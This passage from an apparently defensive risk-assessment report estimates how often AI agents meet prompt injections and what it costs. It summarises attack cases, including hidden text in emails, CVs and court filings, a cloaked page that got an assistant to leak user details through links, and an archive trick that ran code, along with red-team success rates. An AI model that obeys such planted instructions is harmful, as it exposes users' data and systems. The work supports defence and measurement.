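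Insurers use a similar calculation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) starts from severity × probability × exposure, then adjusts for the system, the sector and the risk of many customers losing money at once. It recommends measuring exposure by actual use, such as the number of requests to the model, instead of by company size. The lead author works for an AI underwriting company, which would benefit from demand for AI insurance, but the report acknowledges that public incident databases rarely, if ever, include exact costs. Until insurers have enough claims, it suggests estimating probability from performance tests and the upper end of severity from deliberate attacks on the system.

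### Agents that fail together

Agents that use the same model and receive the same text tend to fail together, as do agents that share a set of skills. This correlation doesn't change the fleet's expected loss, but it concentrates the loss in rare, large events.

Suppose two firms each run 1,000 agents. Each agent has a 0.1% chance per year of being successfully attacked, and each successful attack costs $50,000. At the first firm, the successes are independent. At the second, any text that works on one agent reaches and works on all of them, so in one year in 1,000 all 1,000 agents are successfully attacked.

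| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 37% | 99.9% |
| Yearly loss that the firm stays within in 99 years out of 100 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $173,000 | $1 million |
| Loss in a year when all agents fail | Practically never happens | $50 million |

Reporting only the expected loss would make the firms look equally safe, and reporting only the 99-in-100-year loss would make the second firm look safer. The second firm's managers would also get a misleading picture from experience, since they would have a 99% chance of seeing no successful attack in ten years. The average loss in the worst 5% of years, known as CVaR, shows the difference between the firms. An operator should report it, along with the loss if every agent fails at once.

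Running more agents doesn't remove this risk. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the average loss per agent in a very large fleet:

variance = q × (1 − q) × (S − I)²

Here q is the chance that a shared failure occurs, and S and I are the average losses per agent with and without that failure. The formula does not include the number of agents, so the standard deviation at the second firm is about $1,580 per agent whether it has 1,000 agents or 100,000. At the first firm, it is $50 per agent with 1,000 agents and $5 with 100,000.

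Even a small shared risk can cause most of the variation in total loss. If a shared failure accounts for a tenth of each agent's risk, the standard deviation of the yearly loss for 1,000 agents is about $500,000, ten times what it would be if all failures were independent. The operator should therefore estimate the shared part of λ separately, starting with the items that all its agents read.

Agents that share a model fail together only if they are vulnerable to the same text and that text reaches them. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, but that each company offers several models with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup from another supplier. However, a backup for outages does not protect against injection if the main model is working normally and follows the attacker's instructions. They add that injections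 that spread from agent to agent have appeared only in research demonstrations, and that none has caused a major loss.

Such a risk also raises the price of insurance. Xu and colleagues set a premium by adding a share of CVaR to the expected loss. In one example, a coding agent changes a live database without a trial run. The expected loss is $6,453, but the premium is $12,324, mainly because the CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is about $18,300. In their simulated market, premiums without the CVaR charge were too low to cover claims in most cases, even when the insurer had detailed records of what each agent did.

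### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single value for λ doesn't show how uncertain some of its factors are. The operator can instead give each factor a range that it is 90% confident contains the true value, then calculate a range for λ. A logarithmic scale suits these ranges because the errors are multiplicative. On that scale, the middle of a range from 4 to 160 is about 25, which is about 6.3 times the low end, and the high end is about 6.3 times the middle.

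The table gives illustrative ranges for data theft from the browsing agent.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of the uncertainty in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, pages a year | 36,500 | 146,000 | 4 | 3% |
| π, planted instructions per million pages | 4 | 160 | 40 | 18% |
| Share of those that seek data theft | 0.03% | 3% | 100 | 28% |
| s, share obeyed | 0.2% | 6% | 30 | 15% |
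| L, cost of one theft | $1,000 | $200,000 | 200 | 37% |

The low value for π suits an agent that mostly visits popular sites, and the high value assumes the phrase search found one in every 20 planted instructions. The low share for theft counts only requests for secrets, while the high share is a guess that allows for thieves who hide their text from crawlers. The range for L comes from Moulton and colleagues.

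A short simulation can combine the ranges. A program draws one random value for each factor from a distribution that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, with 5% of draws below the low value and 5% above the high one. It multiplies the five values to get one possible expected loss and repeats the process 100,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 90% range. Two publications on criminal misuse of AI use the same general approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fits distributions to experts' uncertainty about each factor, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) samples from all the factors together for each expert.

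When the draws follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the operator can also calculate the results directly.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts per million agents per year | 2 | 61 | 2,000 | 570 |
| Expected loss per agent per year | $0.01 | $0.86 | $68 | $29 |

The earlier estimate of three thefts per million agents is near the bottom of the range because it used the crawl's figures as measured, while the ranges for π and for the share of thefts allow more for missed instructions than for overcounting. Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together would give a range from 0.09 to 42,000 per million, which is far too wide because the factors are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

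The mean, 570, is more than nine times the median because a few draws are very large. The expected loss should use the mean, but the mean is also the least certain of these numbers. About two-thirds of it comes from the highest 5% of draws, which depend on the assumed shape of the curve beyond what anyone has measured. An operator should therefore report the median and the range as well.

The simulation also assumes that the factors are independent. This could be wrong, because attackers who avoid a crawler's phrase list probably also write instructions that models obey more often. If the share of thefts and s always rose and fell together, the top of the 90% range for thefts would be about 7,500 times the bottom, rather than about 1,000 times. Adding more agents to the fleet will not average out the uncertainty, because all the agents share it. For example, if the crawl missed most hostile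 text, the estimate is too low for every agent.

Simulating attacks one by one works poorly when successes are this rare. At three successes per million agents a year, a simulation of one agent over 10,000 years would contain no successes 97% of the time. The operator should simulate the value of λ first, then draw the number of successes for the whole fleet.

To find which factor widens the range most, the operator can fix each one in turn at its middle value and see how much the range narrows. In this example that factor is L, and the operator can narrow its range without outside data, for instance by limiting payments and the number of records the agent can retrieve. If such limits kept the highest plausible loss to $20,000, the ratio of the highest to the lowest expected loss would fall from about 6,200 to 1,900.

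## Forecasting how fast planted instructions will grow

Operators usually rely on an estimated rate for a year or more, so they need to know how quickly people are adding hostile text. Google found 32% more malicious instructions in Common Crawl's February 2026 snapshot than in its November 2025 snapshot. If that pace lasted, the number would double about every seven and a half months and triple each year.

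### Problems with extrapolating the 32% rise

Google did not publish the counts behind its percentage. If they were small, chance alone could explain the rise. The table gives 95% ranges for three possible starting counts, treating the two scans as independent samples.

| Found in November | Found in February | Range for the quarterly change | Size after a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | −22% to +122% | 0.4 to 24 times |
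| 250 | 330 | +12% to +56% | 1.6 to 5.9 times |
| 2,500 | 3,300 | +25% to +39% | 2.5 to 3.7 times |

The true ranges could be narrower, because many pages appear in both snapshots, or wider, because one site owner can add the same text to a thousand pages at once. Even exact counts would cover only one quarter, so they would not show whether the rise was speeding up, slowing down or due to one site owner.

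The snapshots also differ in size, so if Google counted pages instead of calculating a rate per million, a larger February snapshot could account for part of the rise. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) describes comparability between crawls as a problem for any time series built on Common Crawl.

Other growth figures add little. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that planted instructions may have become more common since their October 2025 snapshot, but they base this on Google's 32% figure, so it isn't independent evidence. The security vendors' growth claims, such as the 340% rise, lack a stable denominator or a traceable source.

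Andrews scanned HTTP headers in September 2026 and found instructions on 30 sites. In the October 2025 crawl, at most 0.15 hosts per million addresses had instructions in their headers. Growth at Google's pace would have raised that to about 0.4 per million by the time of her scan, or about 90 sites in her sample. The shortfall is only weak evidence against rapid growth, because the two scans used different counting rules and most of the text she found was pranks.

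### Arrivals and removals

Khodayari and colleagues also searched the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, for earlier versions of the 9,676 affected pages in their crawl. For each page and each of three dates, they took the closest copy within a week and checked whether it already contained a planted instruction.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had an instruction |
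|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (66%) |

About 7% of the pages gained their instruction in the last three months, 16% in the three months before that, and 12% in the six months before that, so the rate of new instructions did not rise steadily. The 16% comes to about 1,400 pages, and one text in the corpus appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts, so one or two site owners could have caused the whole burst.

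These figures set an upper limit on growth. At least 5,672 of the pages had an instruction in October 2024, and 9,676 had one a year later, an increase of 71%. If any owners removed instructions during the year, the true increase was smaller, because the 5,672 excludes the pages they cleaned. A 71% rise is far below a tripling, but it covers every kind of planted instruction, and malicious ones could have grown faster.

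The archive data can't show how many owners removed their instructions, because the researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025. The table would be the same whether owners removed none of the 2024 instructions or 40% of them. If they removed none, the total rose by up to 71%. If they removed 40%, there must have been about 9,450 affected pages at the start, and the total rose by only 2%.

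When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, 34% of the instructions in page elements were gone, for reasons such as expired listings and changed forms. At that rate, only about 19% would last a year. But if the whole collection had turned over that fast, about 30,000 pages would have been affected in October 2024, and that number would have fallen by two-thirds since.

Job adverts and comments probably come and go within months, while lines in a server's settings stay for years. The January check left out headers, so it does not give a removal rate for the whole collection. A researcher could measure both arrivals and removals by searching every monthly snapshot with the same phrase list and following the same hosts through all of them.

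### The attacker's sums

Past counts are a poor guide if the reasons for planting instructions change. For someone who wants money, the profit from an attack is roughly:

profit = agents reached × success rate × payoff per success − cost of planting

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that most internet users escape harm each year despite weak security because many attacks are unprofitable at scale. An attacker who targets everyone needs to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. An attack can therefore work in a demonstration and still be too unprofitable for anyone to use widely.

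Herley (2012) shows in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that if each attack costs C and each viable target yields a net gain of G, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of viable targets exceeds C / (G + C). If 1% of targets are viable, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. A target is viable only if the attacker can get the money out, so an agent that obeys every instruction but cannot pay or reveal anything valuable isn't viable.

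One web page example is the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found, which asked agents to buy a $3 licence key. Each extra visit costs the scammer almost nothing, so the scammer mainly needs to recover the fixed cost of the site and its search ranking, assumed here to be $500. Four of the 26 models that Zscaler tested paid, so the middle column assumes that the same share of agents able to pay would do so.

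| Share of visiting agents that can pay | Visits needed if 4 in 26 of those pay | Visits needed if 1 in 100 of those pay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,100 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 110,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 million | 17 million |

The $500 figure is invented, but the table shows how an attack that fooled four models in a test could still lose money. The same attack could become profitable without better wording if more people gave their agents a payment card. A higher fee would reduce the number of visits needed, but it would also exceed more agents' spending limits.

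Profitability can change abruptly when attackers choose their targets one by one. Herley calculates that a tenfold fall in the share of viable targets can cut the number of victims found more than a thousandfold, because the attacker wastes so much effort on the others that he pursues only the targets most likely to be viable. The same relation implies that a modest rise in the share of agents worth attacking could produce a much larger rise in attacks.

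Attacks that need effort for each victim reach few people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker looking for rich victims ignores almost everyone. This supports a low estimate of the chance that a targeted campaign hits an ordinary user's assistant, but not a law firm's.

Cheaper attacks would make more targets worth attacking. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues in which the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the attack. If language models cut that cost, attacking software with few users becomes profitable. Google expects more prompt injection for a similar reason, since agents are becoming more valuable targets and criminals are automating their work.

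Better models work in the opposite direction by lowering the success rate of attacks. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser extension, in which 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 1.4% for a newer model with improved safeguards. The tests may not be comparable, but if the success rate did fall eightfold, an attacker would have to reach eight times as many agents to earn the same amount.

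### Spam as a precedent

Email spam shows how the cost of planting can decide whether an attack happens. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and used it to send harmless imitations of its emails. According to Internet News' *Spam Not So Profitable?*, 347,590,389 emails advertising a fake pharmacy produced 10,522 visits to its site and 28 attempted purchases, about one purchase attempt per 12.4 million emails.

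Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008) puts the price of hiring someone to send spam at slightly under $80 per million emails. At that price, the pharmacy campaign would have cost nearly $28,000, or almost $1,000 per sale, and lost money. The owners of the Storm botnet could send the same emails from other people's computers for almost nothing. The researchers estimated that Storm's pharmacy campaigns brought in about $7,000 a day, and some observers suspected that the owners had a stake in the pharmacies.

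Success also depended on what the email asked for. Some Storm emails were meant to infect the recipient's computer, and they only asked the recipient to run a program, not to pay. The researchers' imitations of these succeeded roughly once in 250,000 emails, about fifty times as often as the pharmacy ones. Instructions that ask an agent for something small may likewise spread before instructions that ask for money.

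Phishing gangs, like Storm's owners, already pay to reach inboxes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports a campaign, described by the security company Barracuda on 7 October, that combined an ordinary phishing lure and a password-protected attachment with hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. The attacker does not need an agent with a payment card, because the recipient still opens the attachment. The hidden text costs almost nothing to add and only has to get more people to open it.

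Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was, so we can't use its report to estimate q, the number of emails with hostile instructions per phishing email. The campaign does show that q is above zero, and the little extra effort needed to add instructions to an email is a reason to expect q to rise.

Search spam had different authors. According to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026), site owners were hiding white keywords on white backgrounds 25 years ago to climb Google's rankings. Many were ordinary businesses, and their payoff was more customers. The same article lists recent cases in which people planted instructions for a similar advantage:

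- Hidden text in research preprints from 14 institutions told AI reviewers to give positive reviews.
- Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, to get themselves into the memory of users' assistants.
- A study of 196,682 CVs found hidden injections in roughly 1%.
- A man suing a surgery group in Connecticut hid three-point white text in a court filing, telling AI models to agree with it.

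The CV figure is more than 1,000 times the rate of planted instructions on web pages. A job applicant has good reason to think that software will read his CV, pays nothing to add a line, and stands to gain a job. When all three conditions hold, planted text can become common without any criminal involvement. Penalties also matter, because applicants, authors and litigants sign their names and so have more to lose than anonymous scammers. The court sanctioned the Connecticut plaintiff, and one preprint's authors quietly replaced it.

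Search spam and email spam both became permanent features of the internet, but they suggest different risks. If planted instructions grow like search spam, agents will mostly encounter biased recommendations. If they grow like email spam, agents will encounter attempts at theft and fraud, probably in bursts like the one Emotet caused in Gmail.

### How many agents there are to attack

The number of agents reached is the factor most likely to grow quickly, but it is hard to measure. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a person, so counts of declared bots can miss it. These counts also include programs that aren't agents. In Andrews's scan, for example, 136 sites had classed Common Crawl's archiving program as an AI bot. Agents' share of web traffic is therefore a rough guide at best, and attackers care more about how many agents can make payments or reach private data.

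Marketplaces for add-ons give a clearer trend for one kind of agent. ClawHub offered 18,412 skills on 9 March 2026, and Signals Corps, Andrews's company, published a scan of 81,535 of them on 22 September. The number of skills therefore more than quadrupled in about six and a half months, doubling roughly every three months. The number of agents may have grown more slowly, since one person can publish hundreds of skills. Surveys of how many firms use agents don't measure the amount of use either, since they count a firm that lets one team try a research assistant the same as one that lets agents pay its suppliers.

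Site owners are adapting too, and thousands already point AI systems to files written for AI. If developers start having their agents treat these files as instructions, s will rise. In Andrews's tests, Claude models ignored her planted headers by default, but obeyed them in seven of nine runs when the user told them in the prompt to follow the site's directions.

### Three scenarios to late 2028

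Published forecasts agree that planted instructions will become more common. Google expects both the scale and the sophistication of attacks to grow "in the near future". Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint's researchers think time to get ahead of the threat is running out. Sublime Security expects attacks on mailbox agents to stay rare until such agents are common. None of these forecasts gives a number, so operators have to build their own scenarios.

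The table projects encounters with planted instructions for a firm with 1,000 office assistants, each reading 18,750 web pages and 3,250 outside messages a year. It starts from the crawl's upper limits for confirmed instructions and the middle estimate for email. The growth rates are assumptions, and reading habits and filters are held constant.

| | Nuisance | Search-spam path | Email-spam path |
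|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Owners remove as many instructions as they add, and agents that can pay stay rare | Businesses plant text to promote themselves, often with commercial tools | Criminals earn reliably from agents, and bulk senders add instructions by default |
| Promotional text on web pages | No growth | Triples each year | Triples each year |
| Theft and damaging commands on web pages | No growth | Grows 70% a year | Grows tenfold each year |
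| Phishing emails that carry instructions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| **Encounters in the firm per year, after two years** | | | |
| Promotional web text | 20 | 180 | 180 |
| Theft and damage on web pages | 2 | 7 | 240 |
| Email | 0.8 | 8 | 410 |

The tripling is Google's rate for the malicious category, applied here to promotional text. The 70% is close to the upper limit from the archive data. The tenfold growth and all three email ratios are guesses. On the email-spam path, filters would probably improve because vendors would see many more examples, so 410 may be too high.

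The search-spam path fits the evidence best. In the crawl study, attempts to manipulate reputations already far outnumber theft and damaging commands, and most of the recent cases above involve people promoting themselves or their work. The email-spam path seems less likely within two years because agents that can pay strangers are probably still rare, but the phishing campaign Barracuda found shows one way around that obstacle.

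For an operator worried only about theft, the difference between the first two scenarios matters less than it seems. The earlier 90% range for successful thefts from a browsing agent was 2 to 2,000 per million agents a year, so even a tripling each year for two years would leave the number of thefts within the range the operator already had to consider. The email-spam path would multiply email encounters by 500, which is a reason to watch for signs of it.

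Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are already developing tools for attacking agents with planted instructions. People who share a tool don't each have to write their own attack, but the development of these tools doesn't show that anyone has profited from such attacks.

| Early sign | Scenario it supports | Evidence by October 2026 |
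|---|---|---|
| Repeated scans with one method find a steady number of hosts | Nuisance | None; the header scans used different rules |
| Website software adds promotional instructions for its customers | Search-spam path | Google found text that seemed to come from such a tool |
| A scammer receives money from a real agent | Email-spam path | Unconfirmed; Zscaler's scam wallet showed no payment of the amount requested |
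| Criminals sell ready-made injection tools | Email-spam path | Underhill reports development |
| Many phishing campaigns include text for assistants | Email-spam path | One campaign, of unknown size |
| New wordings replace the old templates | Email-spam path | In the 2025 crawl study, 54 templates made up 95% of instructions |

A firm can check its own mail for signs of which path planted instructions are following. On the search-spam path, 1,000 inboxes would receive about two emails with hostile instructions every three months. On the email-spam path, they would receive about 34 a month. The chance of finding five from separate campaigns in one month on the search-spam path is less than one in 1,000, so a firm that finds that many should stop relying on the lower estimate.

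## Stating the estimate in a safety case and checking it

Crawls, inbox counts and growth scenarios all use attackers' past behaviour to estimate what they will do next. One objection is that attackers choose when and how to strike. A record of few attacks is then weak evidence about next year, and a defence that stops 99% of attacks still fails against someone who keeps trying. A safety case needs to answer this objection before it can rely on an encounter rate.

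### The objection

In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", discusses a Google DeepMind test of an email agent. The agent's earlier conversation contains private details such as a passport number, and the user asks it to summarise an email written by an attacker. Willison argues that the attacker only has to find the few attacks a filter misses, because one success exposes the data. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

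*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises a related doubt about incident records. Its example case, about criminals who use AI for hacking, relies partly on incident monitoring. The paper rates it quite likely that this monitoring misses attacks, since attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices. The paper follows a method that calls such doubts "defeaters" and requires the developer to refute each one, reduce it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and the developer can do none of these, the case has failed.

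A long run of failed attacks doesn't rule out a later success. Willison describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret by emailing an OpenClaw assistant that ran Claude Opus 4.6. None of their 6,000 attempts succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 0.05% per email, or 0.15% per person if each person had only one idea. Both limits apply only to people like those who took part, and Willison notes that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still succeed.

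### Replies and their limits

The objection is weakest for untargeted attacks. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that one text planted on a public page can hijack any agent that processes it, without the attacker picking a victim. Such texts produce a background rate of encounters, and this year's rate is some guide to next year's.

This reply fails when an agent is popular enough that attackers write text only for it. Ayush Paul, a researcher whose work Willison describes, built a page that showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's page-fetching tool. The page claimed that the assistant had to log in by following links letter by letter, which spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site. An ordinary crawl would have received the page without those instructions, however many Claude users had reached it. Anthropic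 has since fixed the vulnerability.

For targeted attacks, an operator can assume that the agent encounters the attack instead of estimating how often it does, setting both π and r to 1. The expected loss per campaign is then s × L, where s is the chance that the whole campaign succeeds. Anthropic tests its models this way: it chose browser environments in which the agent always views the attack, and it gave the attacker many attempts at each scenario.

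| Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, with a detector for injected text | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, with the detector | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, no added safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
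| Browser, with the strongest safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The last column is the right one for a campaign. With the detector on, attackers broke 10% of the coding scenarios, about 55 times the share of attempts that succeeded. With only 40 scenarios, the 95% range is about 3% to 24%.

For L, David C recommends using the worst loss an attacker could cause with direct access to the agent's tools. If that loss is $50,000 and a campaign succeeds 10% of the time, each campaign costs $5,000 on average. The operator can state this figure without knowing how often attackers will try.

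Assuming that the encounter happens helps only if s and L are sound. Anthropic calls its threat model "deliberately permissive", because real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection each time they try. That suggests the figures are too high for many attackers. But in the coding test, the automated attacker practised on earlier models and applied what it learned to Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

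L is sometimes impossible to limit. If an agent can read every client file and send messages anywhere, even a 3% chance per campaign may be intolerable, and David C then advises against using a language model for the job. A safer design follows a rule that Willison quotes from a paper on design patterns: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. OpenAI also recommends designing agents to limit the harm a successful manipulation can do.

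Asking the user to approve risky actions is a weak limit on L unless someone has measured how well it works. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a testing company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid developers refused it. Anthropic, which was promoting its automatic safeguard, estimated that the safeguard would have blocked 89% of the same commands. The developers' low refusal rate is still a warning to any operator whose safety case relies on users to reject dangerous actions.

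A third reply is that banks and insurers already price losses caused by adversaries. Fraudsters change their methods whenever a bank adds a check, yet a bank with millions of cards can budget for fraud because the losses are small, frequent and quick to show up in its records. No such record of claims exists yet for agents, and a single firm has no large pool of similar losses. The reply also fails for agents that share a weakness, since one text could cause most of a decade's losses in a day. Insurance can cover what a leak costs a law firm, but it can't restore the confidentiality of the client's papers.

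### Exposure in published safety documents

Developers and officials have published a good deal on prompt injection since late 2025. None of the documents below gives an encounter rate.

| Document | What it measures or advises | How it treats exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, July 2026 | Success by number of attempts | Assumes the agent always views the attack |
| Anthropic's browser results, November 2025 | Successes as a share of attacks encountered | Gives the attacker 100 attempts per environment |
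| OpenAI's post on Atlas, December 2025 | Attacks found by an automated attacker | Calls the range of places where an agent may meet them "effectively unbounded" |
| Gavish on Google Workspace, April 2026 | Simulated attacks with and without each defence | Gives no figure |
| David C, December 2025 | Official British advice on design and monitoring | Assumes that some risk always remains |

Only Anthropic gives a reason for its assumption, which is that it wants a test harder than most real attacks. That is a good way to test a model, but the operator still has to estimate how often such attacks will occur. OpenAI already scans for injection attempts and blocks them in real time, so it presumably has counts that could help.

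According to VentureBeat, a separate set of guardrails from Meta cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. VentureBeat objects that this grades the guardrails on a benchmark, not a model in a setting that a security team would recognise. Either way, an operator can use the result only for s.

Work on misuse offers a better template for stating a claim against adversaries. The main claim in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) is that an AI assistant's expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold. Testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer plots how many requests each tester gets through against the time spent, then adjusts the curves for measures such as account bans. An operator could draw a similar curve for prompt injection, with the number of attempts in place of time. For several models, the system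 card gives three points on this curve, at one, ten and 15 attempts. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15.

### Writing a claim that could turn out wrong

*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a widely used standard that defines an assurance case, a category that includes safety cases, as an argument that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The sentence "injection attacks are rare in practice" specifies neither an application nor an environment, and no evidence could contradict it because "rare" has no defined limit.

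For the firm with 1,000 office assistants, a better version might read:

> In 2027, the expected number of hostile instructions seeking theft or damage that reach our 1,000 office assistants through web pages and outside email will be no more than 30. No more than 5% of these will lead to theft or damage, and no successful attack will cost more than $5,000. We have about 90% confidence in the first two limits together. The claim covers untargeted attacks on the model, tools and permissions listed in the annex. It expires on 31 December 2027, or earlier if any of the listed changes occurs.

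The 30 comes from the earlier estimates for email and web pages. The high case for email was 15 a year per 1,000 inboxes, and the crawl's limit for theft and damage implies about 2.4 web pages a year. If the crawl search found only one in five such pages, the web figure would be 12 and the total 27, or about 30. The 5% comes from a test the firm would run itself. If none of 60 different hostile instructions succeeds, the rule of three puts s below 5%. The firm can check the $5,000 limit by inspecting its payment caps and the number of records each request can return.

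Multiplying the three limits gives an expected loss of at most $7,500 a year. Each of the first two limits has roughly a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can be about 90% confident that both hold. The firm would need a second claim for targeted attacks, one that assumes the agent encounters the attacker's content and gives a loss per campaign.

"Lead to theft or damage" is safer wording for the claim than "obeyed". In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says works 80% of the time against Claude Code with its automatic safeguard on. The attack gets the agent to unpack an archive and run code that loads a malicious file from the archive. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this is not a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows a malicious instruction. A claim that counted only obeyed instructions would miss this attack,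 even though the user's computer would run the attacker's code.

Including an encounter limit also makes the claim testable within its lifetime. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, describes judging evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a firm claims at most one successful attack in 50 years, but the true rate is one in five years. A year without a success has a 98% chance at the claimed limit and an 82% chance at the true rate, so observing one does little to distinguish the two rates. If the firm notices only one success in five, the chances of a year without a noticed success rise to 99.6% and 96%.

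Encounters are much more informative. If the rate were three a year, the chance of going three months without one would be 47%, but if it were 30 a year, the chance would be only 0.06%. This check works only if the firm's scanner would have found the hostile instructions, so the firm should regularly send itself harmless test instructions and record how many the scanner catches.

### A reviewer's checklist

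Someone checking another firm's estimate can look for the following faults.

| Fault | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| The rate has no denominator | Unknown, so leave the figure out |
| The estimate counts every planted instruction as hostile | Too high, by more than 50 times if only theft and damage matter |
| The operator uses a crawl's rate as the rate for pages its agent visits | Too high for an agent that mostly reads popular sites, and too low for one that reads specialist, logged-in or cloaked pages |
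| The operator applies the success rate of crude web instructions to a targeted attacker | Too low |
| The operator uses the share of successful attempts as the chance that a campaign succeeds | Too low, by about 55 times in the coding test above |
| The success rate comes from a product with safeguards that the operator's agent lacks | Too low |
| The operator treats variants of one attack as separate tests | Upper limit too low |
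| The operator takes an absence of known incidents as an absence of attacks | Too low |
| The data are old | Too high if models have improved since, too low if attacks have grown |

Outdated data can substantially distort the estimate. In the same browser test, without added safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. An operator who upgraded from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 but kept the old figure would overstate the success rate s more than eightfold. A page rate from a 2025 crawl could also be too low by 2027, which would partly cancel the first error. A reviewer should correct each input separately, because an estimate that looks right only because its errors cancel will become wrong when either input changes.

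Repeated attacks are easy to miss because they make a test look large. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, warns that a larger set of attacks may contain one attack many times over. If the 60 instructions in the firm's test were variants of six ideas, the 95% upper limit on s would be about 39% instead of 5%. The reviewer should therefore ask how many distinct attacks a test contained and how the testers decided whether two attacks were distinct.

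### Monitoring after release

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other services. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and early attempts may cause errors. An exposure estimate also requires recording, for each confirmed hostile instruction, the channel it came through, whether it reached the model, what the agent did, and which version of the model and safeguards was running.

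A second source of evidence adds confidence to the extent that it can reveal attacks the first one misses. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of combining criminals' online chat with threat reports from companies' security teams. An operator could similarly combine its own scanner's results with threat reports from other firms.

The count of encounters then updates the estimate. Suppose the firm's starting belief is equivalent to having seen half an encounter in three-quarters of a month. (In statistical terms, this is a gamma distribution.) The middle of that belief is about 3.6 encounters a year, close to the earlier estimates for email and the web combined, with about a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 30. After t months and n encounters, the new estimate per month is:

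(0.5 + n) / (0.75 + t)

| Encounters in the first three months | New estimate per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0–6 |
| 4 | 14 | 5–27 |
| 8 | 27 | 14–44 |

If the firm recorded four encounters, its estimate would rise well above the starting point, but it could still make the claim. After eight, the upper end of the range would exceed 30, and the firm could no longer make the claim with the same confidence. The starting belief is weak, so the firm's own data soon outweigh it. An operator should want this when published rates are so uncertain.

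The firm should count distinct campaigns instead of individual emails, and divide the count by the scanner's sensitivity.

The firm also needs a rule for acting before the year ends. If the true rate is 30 encounters a year, the chance of eight or more in at least one calendar month that year is only about 5%, so eight in a month is a reasonable trigger. Other changes should reopen the claim even if the count stays low.

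| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the agent's software | s |
| New filter, or a new way of reading pages | r, and s if the test included the old one |
| New tool, permission or payment limit | L, and s for the new kind of action |
| New channel, such as marketplace skills | N, π and r for that channel |
| Someone publishes a working attack on the same model | s, especially for targeted attacks |
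| The firm takes on work that attackers would pay to see | The chance of a targeted campaign |

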